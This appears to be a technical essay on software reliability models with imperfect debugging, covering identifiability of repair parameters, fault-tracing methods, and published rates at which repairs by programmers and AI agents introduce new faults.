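Some modellers account for faulty repairs by assuming that the program has infinitely many faults from the start. Wagner and Fischer (2006) do so in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* "because of imperfect debugging and updates". They rank the faults by how likely each is to cause a failure in one use of the program, and treat each probability as a fixed fraction of the one before. They had seen this pattern in several Siemens projects.

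Suppose the most active fault has a 10% chance of causing a failure in each use, and each later fault has 95% of the chance of the one before. Users then encounter about 101 different faults in the first 1,000 uses and 146 in the first 10,000. Every further tenfold increase in use reveals about 45 more, so the number grows very slowly but without limit.

Wagner and Fischer acknowledge that computing values from the model requires an upper limit on the number of faults. The limit makes little difference at first. Limiting the example to 200 faults lowers the expected number found in 10,000 uses by less than one. After a million uses, however, users have found nearly all 200, while the infinite model predicts 236.

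In both versions, each fault counts once and no repair adds another. Imperfect debugging is the reason for assuming an infinite supply of faults, but the equations don't represent it separately. The model therefore cannot be used to estimate k or to show how better repairs would change the forecast. In Wagner and Fischer's tests on five projects, it forecast failures more consistently than its rivals, although at least one rival was more accurate on each project. That result supports the assumed pattern of failure rates, which a program with a large but finite number of faults could also have.

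The Linux kernel may be such a program. Before 2026, the number of follow-ups to a fix grew with the logarithm of time, as it would if the failure rates of faults were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The new search methods of 2026 then had at least as strong an effect on code eight to ten years old as on recent code. Beale concludes that the supply of faults may be finite but much larger than the earlier curves implied. The earlier decline in the rate of discovery partly reflected how hard the remaining faults were to find.

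### When new faults differ from old ones

The calculations so far use the same failure rate for new and old faults. A different rate for new faults changes when failures happen but not the total number, because each fault still causes one failure before its repair. Suppose a = 100, p = 1 and β = 0.5, and original faults cause failures at a rate of 0.02 an hour. The expected total is 200 failures in every row of the table.

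| Failure rate of each new fault (per hour) | Failures per hour after 13 hours | Failures per hour after 200 hours | Failures per hour after 1,000 hours | Faults left after 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 44 |
| 0.02 | 1.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 2.79 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2 |

If new faults rarely cause failures, the program looks better after 200 hours than it would with equal rates, but it contains three times as many faults. After 1,000 hours of testing, it still fails about once every 26 hours. If new faults often cause failures, the failure rate rises from 2 to 2.79 an hour in the first 13 hours, even though the number of faults is falling. A manager could easily conclude, wrongly, that repairs are ruining the program.

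Failures caused by new faults may also do more harm. At β = 0.1, the 100 original faults lead to about 11 new ones. If a failure from a new fault does ten times as much harm as one from an original fault, the total harm is 211 units instead of 111. The failures still end, but the new faults cause more than half of the harm.

The threshold moves only if new faults are harder to repair without adding more faults. Suppose each repair of an original fault adds 0.1 new faults on average, while each repair of a new fault adds 1.2 more of the same kind. If b = 0.02 for all faults, the expected number of faults falls from 100 to about 20 in the first 167 hours, then rises back to 100 by hour 621. An estimate from early repairs would put k near 0.9, but the long-run outcome depends on repairs of new faults, for which k = −0.2.

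When there are several types of fault, an analyst can tabulate how many faults of each type a repair of each type creates. Failures die away if the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which successive generations of faults eventually grow or shrink, is below 1. Beale made such a table for security fixes to the Linux kernel, grouped by size. Fixes of more than 50 lines needed an average of about 0.24 follow-ups within 180 days, compared with 0.03 for fixes of up to ten lines. But most follow-ups were small whatever the size of the original fix, and the largest eigenvalue was 0.066, close to the 0.061 follow-ups per fix in the simpler one-type model.

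## What failure records can reveal about faulty repairs

Whether a repeatedly repaired program eventually stops failing depends largely on k, the net number of faults removed per repair. Most projects record when their programs fail, but k is hard to estimate from these failure times because many different values of k predict exactly the same failures. This is partly why published estimates of β, the number of new faults per repair, can change greatly with the fitting method.

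Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if different values of it always give different probabilities for the data. If two values give the same probabilities, no amount of data can show which is right. Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what the observer records. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) gives an example from microbiology, in which a histogram of population sizes contains no information about the growth rate, however many measurements go into it, but the order of those measurements reveals it. Unstable estimates of the total number of faults are a separate difficulty, since they tend to improve as failures accumulate.

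### Two programs with the same failure curve

The general curve m(t) = (a/k)(1 − e^(−kbt)) depends only on a/k and kb, so doubling both a and k while halving b leaves it unchanged.

In the earlier example of Ohba and Chou's model, a program starts with 100 faults, each causing failures at a rate of 0.02 an hour, and half of the repairs add a new fault, so k = 0.5. A program that starts with 200 faults, each with a rate of 0.01 an hour, and is repaired perfectly has the same curve, m(t) = 200(1 − e^(−0.01t)).

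| | Faulty repairs (k = 0.5) | Perfect repairs (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults at the start | 100 | 200 |
| Expected failures in first 100 hours | 126.4 | 126.4 |
| Failures per hour after 100 hours | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expected faults left after 100 hours | 36.8 | 73.6 |
| Further failures if repairs continue as before | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Further failures if repairs become perfect | 36.8 | 73.6 |

The difference matters to a manager considering changing the repair process. Suppose that after 100 hours the manager could pay a second programmer to review every repair, and that the reviews would prevent all new faults. This would halve the number of future failures in the program with faulty repairs but would not reduce it in the other program. The manager cannot tell from the failure curve which program the team has.

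If failures follow an NHPP, m(t) determines every probability, so two programs with the same m(t) could not be told apart even with a million failure records from each. Huynh therefore fixes the repair parameter at 1 before fitting a model.

### Faults with unequal failure rates

Some faults cause failures more often than others, and the mixture of rates affects the shape of the curve. Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud (1995), in *Mixture models for reliability of software with imperfect debugging*, asked whether this variation makes β identifiable. In their model, each fault has its own failure rate, drawn at random from a distribution G. When a fault causes a failure, the repair removes it and, with probability β, adds a new one whose rate is another draw from G.

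They proved that if the analyst knows β, the mean curve determines both the initial number of faults and G. If the analyst does not know β, it does not. The reason lies in how the failures add up. Let f(t) be the probability density of the time between a fault's appearance and its failure. Then the failure intensity satisfies

λ(t) = af(t) + β ∫₀ᵗ λ(s)f(t − s)ds.

The first term comes from the original faults, and the integral comes from faults that repairs added at earlier times s. Even if the analyst knows λ(t) exactly, every β with 0 ≤ β < 1 fits perfectly, because for each one the equation has a solution in which f comes from a possible mixture of failure rates.

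For example, suppose a perfectly repaired program has 100 faults, half with a rate of 0.02 an hour and half with a rate of 0.002. A program that starts with 50 faults and has β = 0.5 has exactly the same mean curve if about 70% of its faults, old and new, have a rate of 0.030 and the rest have a rate of 0.0026.

*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991) includes a study by Miller and Ariela Sofer that describes the perfect-repair case in general terms. If usage is random and steady and every repair is perfect, the failure intensity is completely monotone, meaning that it falls at a slowing rate and its higher derivatives keep alternating in sign. Virtually every completely monotone intensity can also arise from perfect repair, so a curve with this shape almost never rules out perfect repair.

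A rising failure rate can be evidence of faulty repairs. If new faults cause failures more often than old ones, the rate can rise at first even while the number of faults falls. Under steady use, the rate would not rise if every repair were perfect. But testers may also have switched to harder tests, so the analyst needs to know that usage was steady before attributing the rise to repairs.

Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud also found special families of G for which the mean curve does determine β. One is the gamma family, which Littlewood used for fault rates in a model that came after his model with Verrall. When the rates follow a gamma distribution, no mean curve with perfect repair coincides with one for which β is above zero. Equal rates are not such a family, as the two programs in the table show.

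This gives the analyst an estimate of β, but the estimate depends on assuming a gamma distribution. Another distribution of rates would give the same curve with a different β, so the curve cannot confirm the assumption. Van Pul describes the way Littlewood assigned rates to faults as "rather ad hoc".

### Why the scatter contains more information

Fakhre-Zakeri and Slud proved that the full probability law of the failure count, over any period however short, determines β, G and the initial number of faults. Besides the mean curve, the full law includes how much the count varies and how later failures depend on earlier ones.

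The extra information comes from random variation in the failure rate after a repair, as the first repair in each of the table's two programs shows. Both programs start with 2 failures an hour. With perfect repairs, the rate after the first repair is certain to be 1.99. With faulty repairs, it is equally likely to be 1.98, if the repair adds no fault, or 2.00, if it does, so the average is still 1.99.

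Let D be the average fall in the failure rate at the first repair and V the variance of the new rate. Then

D = (1 − β)b and V = β(1 − β)b², so V/D² = β/(1 − β).

With faulty repairs, D = 0.01 and V = 0.0001, so V/D² = 1, which gives β = 0.5. With perfect repairs, V and β are both zero. Nobody can observe the rate directly, but its variation slightly changes the distribution of the wait for the second failure.

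The effect grows as repairs accumulate, for the same reason that branching processes vary more than an NHPP. Suppose many teams independently test and repair their own copies of the same program for 100 hours. The copies average 126.4 failures whether repairs are faulty or perfect, but the standard deviation is 8.5 with faulty repairs and 6.8 with perfect ones. By the end of debugging, every copy with perfect repairs has failed exactly 200 times, while copies with faulty repairs have failed 200 times on average, with a standard deviation of 14.

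Biologists use the same principle to separate births from deaths. Huynh, Scott and Thomas (2022) show in *Inferring Density-Dependent Population Dynamics Mechanisms through Rate Disambiguation for Logistic Birth-Death Processes* that over a short time the average change in a cell population gives births minus deaths, while the variance of the change gives births plus deaths. A colony with 30 births and 20 deaths an hour grows as fast as one with 110 births and 100 deaths, but the variances of their hourly changes are about 50 and 210.

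Cells are easier to count than faults, however, and scatter does not help with every kind of record. In *Parameter inference for partially observed branching processes*, Baldassarri, Mandjes and Wang (2026) study a population of juveniles and adults with random immigration. They can estimate the rates of survival, reproduction and immigration from the total population alone, using its mean, its variance and the correlation between successive counts. The number of adults alone is not enough, because a population with many births and poor survival can then look exactly like one with few births and good survival.

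An analyst with only failure times faces a similar ambiguity. Suppose that all faults have the same failure rate, and that 95% of repairs remove their target while 30% add a new fault. In Kremer's birth–death process, a repair lowers the number of faults with probability 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 and raises it with probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. These probabilities are unchanged if 70% of repairs remove their target and 5% add a fault. In general, replacing p with 1 − β and β with 1 − p leaves both probabilities unchanged. Even the full joint distribution of the failure times therefore determines k, here 0.65, but not whether the programmers' main problem is failed repairs or new faults.

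A more practical obstacle is that one project produces only one record. Van Pul shows that no one can tell the Jelinski–Moranda model from the Goel–Okumoto model using a single record, although the number of initial faults is fixed in the first and random in the second. Measuring the scatter between projects requires several comparable projects. In the example, an analyst would need about 40 copies of the program, each with its own testers and programmers, to distinguish faulty from perfect repairs by the variance after 100 hours at about two standard errors. Researchers have tried testing many identical copies of a program independently, but van Pul reports that they rarely use this method because it takes so much time.

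### Slud's test for perfect debugging

*Testing for Imperfect Debugging in Software Reliability* (Slud, 1997) uses a score test in the same model to check whether repairs add faults. The null hypothesis is that β = 0, and the alternative is that β is above 0. The analyst fits the model with β = 0, then calculates how quickly the likelihood of the failure record would rise if β increased slightly. A rise too steep to attribute to chance is evidence against perfect debugging.

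To decide how steep is too steep, the analyst needs to know how the statistic varies in large samples. Slud studied large samples by considering larger and larger programs, whose initial number of faults grows with their size. Testing the same program for longer would not provide an unlimited sample, because the program may run out of faults. The usual method is to divide the statistic by the square root of the sample size, which normally gives it a stable, bell-shaped distribution.

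Slud found that this method fails for some important models, including Jelinski–Moranda. The scaled statistic becomes degenerate, meaning its variation disappears as the program grows, so the usual significance thresholds no longer apply.

As with the failed repairs in Goel and Okumoto's Markov model, a program with 100 faults and β = 0.1 has the same average failure rates as a perfectly repaired program with about 111 faults, each causing failures slightly less often. When an analyst fits the model with β = 0, the estimates of a and b therefore account for almost all of the effect of the new faults.

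The remaining evidence is the size of each drop in the failure rate. In the earlier example, the faulty repair process lowers the rate by either 0.02 or nothing at each repair, while perfect repairs lower it by 0.01 every time. When the program is failing twice an hour, these drops are at most 1% of the rate, too small to distinguish from the random variation in the waiting times. The drops become a large share of the rate only when few faults are left, and by then few failures remain to be observed.

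Slud illustrated the statistics with failure data that Musa published in 1980 and concluded that they can still be important for diagnosing when a simple model is inadequate. This is a more modest use than testing for faulty repairs. A surprising value would be a sign that some assumption of the simple model is wrong, but that assumption could be, for example, that all faults have equal rates rather than that repairs are perfect.

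### How far to trust a fitted curve

Setting k to 1 removes one source of ambiguity, but a finite record may still leave the shape of the curve uncertain. Quyet-Thang Huynh tested this in 2026 by simulating 1,000 failure histories from known curves. Each history had 50 time intervals and an expected total of either 100 or 500 failures. Huynh fitted a curve to each history and counted the curve's inflections, the points where the failure rate switches between rising and falling.

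The software classified the fitted curves correctly, but 355 of them had a different number of inflections from the curve that generated the data. Huynh deliberately included many borderline cases, such as curves with an inflection at the end of the test, so ordinary projects may have a lower error rate. But managers often face this borderline case, because they want to know whether the failure rate has just begun to fall.

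Huynh also tried a procedure meant to report every number of inflections consistent with the data. For 500 of the histories, it returned every number the model allowed, which was correct but useless. For a group of 200 histories with an inflection near the end of the test, it gave a single number only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong. Huynh does not rule out better procedures.

Sofer and Miller's method also shows how little a failure record may determine about future failures. It fits a failure rate without a preset formula, then finds the highest and lowest continuations consistent with perfect repair, using a limited number of the conditions for complete monotonicity. In the example with 126 expected failures, the rate after 100 hours is 0.74 an hour and falling by 0.0074 each hour. With conditions on the first three orders of differences, the lowest continuation is a straight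 line that reaches zero at 200 hours, after about 37 more failures. The highest levels off permanently at 0.37 failures an hour. Both continue the same observed curve, so the forecast that failures will end comes from the analyst's choice of formula.

### Records that would settle the question

An analyst who has an independent estimate of a, the initial number of faults, can find k in the basic model. The curve in the example gives a/k = 200, so if a = 100, k must be 0.5. One way to estimate a is fault seeding, in which a test leader secretly adds artificial faults to the program before testing. If testers then find half of the artificial faults, they have probably found about half of the real ones. Van Pul warns that artificial faults are usually easier to find, so the method tends to underestimate the number of real ones. An estimate of 80 faults instead of 100 would give k = 0.4 and make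 the repairs look worse than they are.

Repeated failures from the same fault can also help show whether repairs were faulty. If the team in the example stops making repairs after 100 hours but continues testing for another 100, the program fails about 74 times on average, whether the earlier repairs were faulty or perfect. But these failures come from about 32 different faults if the repairs were faulty and about 47 if they were perfect. Analysts commonly count only the first failure from each fault, which discards this evidence.

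The sizes of the changes can also help, if van Pul's assumption is correct that the expected number of new faults is proportional to the number of changed lines. Suppose the program in the example has 10,000 lines and each repair changes 50. If every line, original or changed, has an average of δ faults, then a = 10,000δ and β = 50δ. Since a/(1 − β) = 200, δ must be 0.01, so the program started with 100 faults and β is 0.5. But if a changed line is twice as likely to contain a fault as an original line, the same curve gives a = 67 and β = 0.67.

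The most direct evidence of faulty repairs is a record of which change caused each fault. In the example with faulty repairs, the program fails about 126 times in the first 100 hours, about 86 times from original faults and 40 from faults that repairs added. With perfect repairs, no failures would come from a repair. Such a record from a single project could therefore show whether repairs added faults, which would otherwise require dozens of copies of the program.

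The analyst still has to allow for new faults that have not yet caused a failure. Dividing 40 by 126 gives only 0.32 new faults per repair, because another 23 are still hidden. A fault added by a repair at time T causes a failure by time t with probability 1 − e^(−b(t − T)). Using the links, the analyst can estimate b from the original faults alone and then add up these probabilities over all the repairs. The sum is about 80, and 40/80 gives the correct value of 0.5, with a standard error of roughly 0.06 if b is known.

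A log that identifies the fault behind every failure would also distinguish faults that repairs failed to remove from faults that repairs added. In the earlier comparison, 100 repairs either leave 5 old faults in place and add 30 new ones, or leave 30 in place and add 5. The failure times look the same in both cases, but the log would show whether programmers keep returning to old faults or keep creating new ones.

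Many projects do not keep such a log. The database in van Pul's study at Philips gave each fault a report number and recorded its date, priority and part of the program, but not the change that caused it. Even when programmers record causes, the estimate of β is accurate only if they trace each fault correctly. If they miss a quarter of the links in the example, the estimate falls from 0.5 to about 0.38.

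## How often repairs by programmers and AI agents add faults

Failure times seldom show whether repairs add faults, so researchers study change histories, bug reports and individual repairs instead. Their published rates of faulty repair run from about 4% to nearly 40%, partly because they count different things:

- A repair can leave the original fault in place, like the repair to the February program that corrected only 1900. This lowers p, the chance that a repair removes its target, but does not affect β, the number of new faults per repair.
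- A repair can break something else, like the February repair that made the answer for 2000 wrong. This raises β.
- A repair can pass its tests and still be wrong. If the only test enters 1900, both of these repairs pass, so a count of such repairs mixes failed removals with new faults.
- A repair can add a security flaw, for example by letting users enter a year so long that it overwrites other data in memory. This also raises β, but a count of security flaws misses every other kind of new fault.

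Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, define the first two exactly. The "coverage" of a repair is the set of inputs that used to trigger the fault and now give the right result. Its "disruption" is the set of other inputs on which the repaired program goes wrong. The first February repair covers only 1900. The second covers every triggering year but disrupts every year divisible by 400, such as 2000.

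Many researchers count both kinds of bad repair together. If each bad repair leaves exactly one more fault than a perfect repair would, the share of bad repairs is 1 − k, where k is the net number of faults removed per repair. The count therefore gives an estimate of k but not of β.

### Tracing a fault to an earlier repair

To measure β, a researcher must find which change created each fault. The usual tool is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in 2005. It lists the lines that a repair removed or altered and finds the previous change to each one. It then discards changes that could not have caused the fault, such as those made after the bug was reported. If a remaining change was itself a repair, the researcher counts that repair as faulty.

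SZZ would fail on the February program. The fault is a missing rule, so a correct repair may only add lines, which leaves the algorithm no removed lines to trace. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* that about 17% of repairs to the Linux kernel remove no lines, and that more than 13% of the changes that caused faults had no file in common with the later repair.

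The algorithm can also attribute a fault to the wrong change. Suppose one programmer corrects a misspelt name in the line that returns 29, and another later rewrites that line to add the century rule. SZZ attributes the fault to the spelling correction, which was harmless, because it was the last change to the line before the rewrite. Errors like this inflate β in code that programmers repair often.

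Lyu and colleagues could measure SZZ's errors because kernel programmers have, since 2013, labelled repairs with the change that caused the fault. They tested six versions of SZZ against 76,046 of these labels. Precision (the share of flagged changes that had caused faults) and recall (the share of fault-causing changes that the algorithm flagged) both lay between 0.40 and 0.60. An algorithm with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.6 flags 67 changes for every 100 that caused faults, while one with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.4 flags 150. If precision and recall are equal, the algorithm flags the right number of changes, even though about half of them did not cause faults.

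The highest published rate comes from similar tracing. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, Purushothaman and Perry studied nearly two million lines of telephone exchange software and concluded that nearly 40% of repairs introduced new faults. They assumed that if a repair altered a line that an earlier change had also altered, the earlier change was in error. They recognised that the fault might be older than both changes, but ruled this out after looking at a sample.

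The 40% also appears to have the wrong denominator. It comes from a chart that covers only lines programmers changed more than once and shows what share of the later changes were repairs. Suppose programmers make 1,000 repairs and later change the lines of 100 of them again, in 40 cases to correct a fault. The chart would show 40%, but at most 4% of the original repairs were faulty. Purushothaman and Perry's other results also make 40% hard to believe. They found an error rate of nearly 50% only for changes of more than 500 lines, and about 95% of all changes were shorter than 50 lines.

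Labels written by programmers avoid this guesswork, but the count depends on how long the researcher waits. Beale used the kernel's labels to count follow-ups, which are later repairs that name an earlier repair as the cause of the fault. Repairs from 2018 to 2023 had 2.4 follow-ups per hundred within 30 days, 5.2 within 180 days and 8.4 within three years.

### Rates for programmers

Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), sampled repairs of faults found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs were incorrect and affected users. If each incorrect repair left one extra fault, k was at most 0.76 to 0.85, and a program with 100 faults would fail at least 117 to 132 times. Concurrency faults, which arise when several operations run at once, were the hardest to repair, with 39% of those repairs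 incorrect.

Gu and colleagues looked for bad repairs among bug reports that programmers had closed and then reopened. In the records of the Apache projects, they counted 1,977 bad repairs among 31,201 reports, or 6.3%. They emphasise a figure of 9%, which also includes 830 duplicate reports, although a duplicate only reports the same fault again. Both percentages are shares of reports rather than repairs, and some reports never lead to a repair.

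One of the cases, from the JavaScript interpreter Rhino, includes both kinds of mistake. The first repair missed some of the inputs that triggered the fault. The second covered them all but broke other behaviour, which the regression tests (checks that old features still work) detected. The third succeeded. Three repairs removed one fault, so k for this sequence was one third.

*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to measuring β alone. A regression is a fault that breaks a feature that used to work. The researchers collected 1,579 regressions and 1,542 changes that repaired them, and found that 60 of those changes, or 3.9%, caused another regression in the collection. This is a lower limit for β, since it omits new faults that nobody reported or that were not regressions. Both the cause and the repair were known for only 1,128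 of the regressions.

The longest chains contained three regressions. In one, a repair stopped a crash in the code that manages memory for Intel graphics chips, but left the kernel unable to detect the memory size on an older chip. The repair for that problem caused a third regression. The driver's main developer wrote about wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Closing the chain took 290 days.

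In Beale's kernel data, repairs made from 2021 to 2025 had 7.7 follow-ups per hundred within two years, compared with 12.4 for ordinary changes. Repairs had fewer because they are smaller, with a median of six changed lines compared with 15 for ordinary changes. Among changes of the same size, repairs had 1.1 to 1.5 times as many follow-ups as ordinary changes. The rate for repairs hardly moved between 2018 and 2023, so there is no sign that kernel programmers were getting better at making repairs.

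*RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of changes to the Firefox browser introduced new faults despite automated tests and code review. This figure is a poor substitute for β because it covers new features as well as repairs. It also understates the true rate, because some faults are never found or never linked to the change that caused them.

Security repairs provide one of the few estimates that separate p from β. Beale cites a survey of more than 4,000 such repairs in 682 open-source projects. An estimated 7% of the repairs were incomplete and 5% broke something else, which gives p = 0.93, β = 0.05 and k = 0.88. The researchers extrapolated from 50 cases they read by hand, so sampling error alone could move either percentage by about two points.

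Beale also cites Yomtov's finding that 3.2% of published kernel security flaws came from repairs of other such flaws. The kernel has about as many security repairs as published flaws, so this is roughly 0.03 new security flaws per security repair. Undiscovered flaws would raise the figure.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 faulty security repairs to the kernel. Eleven left part of the original flaw in place. The other 15 failed to correct it properly or added a new one. In one case, programmers corrected the same flaw in several file systems but missed another. In a second case, a programmer cleared one variable twice and never cleared its neighbour, and the resulting data leak went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues found their cases by searching for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect",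 so the sample can't be used to estimate how often repairs go wrong.

The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that about 7% of repairs contain a new fault and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. These figures are industry-wide estimates, not counts from a defined sample.

| Source | What the rate counts | Rate | Implied value |
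|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect repairs to four operating systems | 14.8–24.4% | k at most 0.76–0.85 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Linux repairs that caused another regression | 3.9% | β at least 0.04 |
| Beale | Follow-ups to Linux repairs within two years | 7.7 per 100 | k at most 0.92 |
| Survey cited by Beale | Security repairs in 682 projects | 7% incomplete, 5% harmful | p = 0.93, β = 0.05, k = 0.88 |
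| Jones, in *Incorrect bug fixes* | Repairs containing a new fault | 7%, over 20% in poor code | β about 0.07, or over 0.20 |
| Gu and colleagues | Bad repairs per Apache bug report | 6.3% | None, as reports are not repairs |
| *RippleGUItester* | Firefox changes of all kinds that added faults | 12.2% | None, as most changes may not be repairs |

Most of these rates are lower limits, but the true rates would have to be several times higher for k to fall to zero. If programmers stopped adding features to such programs, repairs would eventually remove all the faults.

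### Larger repairs

Van Pul assumed that the expected number of new faults is proportional to the number of lines in a change, but could not test this at Philips. Beale's data on 101,161 kernel repairs provide a partial test.

| Lines changed | Follow-ups per 100 repairs within two years |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 5.7 |
| 21–40 | 13.8 |
| 81–160 | 35.1 |
| 161–320 | 57.4 |
| 321–1,000 | 63.1 |

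Follow-ups increase with size, but less than proportionally. For a repair of s lines, the expected number within two years is about

0.004 + 0.013s^0.7,

so doubling the size of a repair multiplies the number of follow-ups by about 1.6. A straight line fits fairly well up to 200 lines. Extended further, it reaches one follow-up per repair at about 270 lines, the size at which repairs would stop reducing the number of faults. The actual repairs of 321 to 1,000 lines had only 0.63 follow-ups each, although there were just 122 of them.

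The formula gives 0.18 follow-ups for one repair of 40 lines and 0.28 in total for four repairs of ten lines, so it does not support dividing large repairs into small ones. It does not show that dividing a repair does harm either, because one follow-up to a large repair may correct several faults, and reviewers may examine large repairs more closely.

Purushothaman and Perry found a similar pattern for changes of all kinds. They checked an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes are wrong, and found a rate below 4% in their data. The journal version of their work, *Toward understanding the rhetoric of small source code changes*, gives the same figure. Adding a line caused an error about 2% of the time, and modifying one did so nearly 5% of the time.

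### AI repairs that pass their tests

Researchers often test AI agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a problem report and the code, and its repair counts as successful if it passes a set of tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines whether repairs that pass these tests are correct.

The audit found two problems. First, the benchmark left out test files that the project's programmers had not modified in the original repair. Those files can contain the tests most likely to reveal that a repair has broken an existing feature, and leaving them out made the agents' scores significantly too high. Second, some of the agents' repairs passed the tests but behaved differently from the programmers' repair. The audit found these with PatchDiff, a tool that generates new tests on which two repairs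 give different results.

A repair that gives a different result may still be correct, because the problem report may leave some behaviour open and the agent may have made another reasonable choice. The share of repairs that differ is therefore an upper limit on the share that PatchDiff has shown to be wrong. The differing repairs also include both incomplete repairs and new faults, so their share does not give a value for β.

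A benchmark score is not an estimate of p either. If an agent attempts 100 repairs and the tests accept 60, its score is 60%. If six of the accepted repairs are wrong, a team that installs only accepted repairs gets 54 correct ones out of 60, or 90%. An agent with a higher score could do more damage if its mistakes were harder to detect. Newer agents score far higher than those of early 2025 because they solve more problems, but their scores don't measure how many of their accepted repairs add faults.

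### AI models that revise the same code repeatedly

Testing whether an agent's mistakes accumulate requires a series of repairs. In an experiment described in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), AI models revised code ten times in succession under several kinds of instruction. Some revisions improved security, but later ones often cancelled the gain by adding subtler flaws, and the code was less secure overall by the end. This also happened when the models were told to improve security, as they corrected obvious flaws but introduced others.

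Flaws built up faster in later rounds, and more complex code had more of them. A constant β cannot describe this. Suppose each round removes one flaw and adds 0.5 in the first round, 0.6 in the second, 0.7 in the third and so on. After five rounds the code has 1.5 fewer flaws than at the start. The sixth round adds as many flaws as it removes, and after 11 rounds the code has as many flaws as it did at the start. A programmer who saw only the first five rounds would expect the next six to reduce flaws further. The code also looked more sophisticated after each round, so programmers might trust it more as it got worse.

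*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 96 chains of revisions by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed. Security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the instructions stressed it. The paper attributes this to competing goals. While improving speed or features, the model gradually departed from the security requirements, for example by removing code that checks input.

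The 28.6% is not a rate per revision. If each chain had ten rounds, an independent 3.3% chance in each round of permanently making security worse would produce that figure. It also cannot be a share of all 96 chains, since 27 chains would be 28.1% and 28 would be 29.2%.

A repair follows a failure and targets a particular fault, whereas the models in these experiments had to keep improving code whether or not it had failed. They could add code in every round, as programmers do when they develop new features, so part of the deterioration may resemble the steady inflow of faults from new code.

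A researcher could measure β for an agent by giving it a program with known faults, reporting one failure at a time, and running a large hidden set of tests after each repair. The tests would have to show separately whether the repair removed the target fault and whether it broke anything else. Repeating this over many rounds would also show whether β rises as the agent's own code accumulates.

### What lowers and raises the rate

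Tests and reviews lower β by stopping bad repairs before anyone installs them. Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed repairs would add a fault, and regression tests reject 14 of those and none of the others. Programmers then install 86 repairs, of which six add a fault, so β falls from 0.20 to 0.07. If a reviewer stops three of those six, β falls to about 0.036. The reviewer helps less if the faults the tests miss are also the ones that people tend to overlook.

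Regression tests can catch a fault only if someone can run the program under the conditions in which it fails. Xiao and colleagues found that 85.8% of the regressions in chains in their collection were in device drivers and three other parts of Linux that depend closely on hardware. They point out that programmers with limited test inputs can hardly check a repair on every device it affects.

Gu and colleagues built a tool that checks repairs beyond what ordinary tests cover. It uses one failing input to derive a logical description of related inputs that trigger the same fault, then checks whether any of them still fail after the repair. If one does, the tool gives it to the programmer as a counterexample. The description covers only some of the inputs that trigger the fault, so a repair that passes may still be incomplete.

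A complete proof would cover all inputs, but it would show only that the program meets its written specification. If the specification for the February program wrongly said that century years are never leap years, a programmer could prove the harmful repair correct.

Rolling back (undoing) a bad repair limits the damage but doesn't raise p. It removes the new fault and restores the old one, so the net removal is zero. Rolling back is worthwhile if the repair added more faults than it removed, or a more serious one. Liu and colleagues observe that programmers who mistake a symptom for the cause usually have to undo the repair and start again.

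Repairs to unfamiliar code probably add faults more often. Yin and colleagues found that 27% of incorrect repairs came from programmers who had never worked on the files before. This figure alone does not show that inexperience was the cause, because newcomers may also have made 27% of the correct repairs. If they made only 10% of the correct ones, and 20% of all repairs were incorrect, then 40% of newcomers' repairs would be wrong, compared with 17% of everyone else's.

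### The rush to repair in 2026

AI tools found many old security flaws in 2026, and programmers hurried to repair them before attackers could use them. Kernel programmers repaired about 3,000 published security flaws a year in 2024 and 2025, and 8,283 in the first eleven months of 2026. Beale also cites Yomtov's report of a substantial rise in faulty security repairs that year.

The number of new flaws can rise because there are more repairs, even if the repairs are no worse. At the same rate of 0.032 new security flaws per repair, 3,000 repairs add about 96 flaws and 8,283 add about 265. Comparing how often kernel repairs of different ages needed follow-ups is more informative.

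| Age of the repair | Follow-ups per 1,000 repairs per year, 2025 | Follow-ups per 1,000 repairs per year, May–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 275 | 133 |
| 30–180 days | 69 | 72 |
| 180 days–1 year | 23 | 52 |
| 1–3 years | 9.7 | 31 |

Follow-ups increased only for repairs more than six months old. Programmers had made nearly all of those repairs before the rush peaked, so haste cannot explain the increase. More thorough searching could have caused it by exposing mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.

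At the 2025 rates, a hundred new repairs would have 5.1 follow-ups in their first 180 days, compared with 4.1 at the 2026 rates. Repairs may have improved, perhaps with help from AI tools. But programmers busy with old flaws may also have been slower to notice new ones, and many repairs were to old code that few people may use. It is too early to tell whether the rush has raised β in the kernel.

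Installing repairs also carries risks. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the US National Security Agency all had failures within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said nothing indicated that the outages were linked or that an attack had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade and said the outage did not stem from AI.

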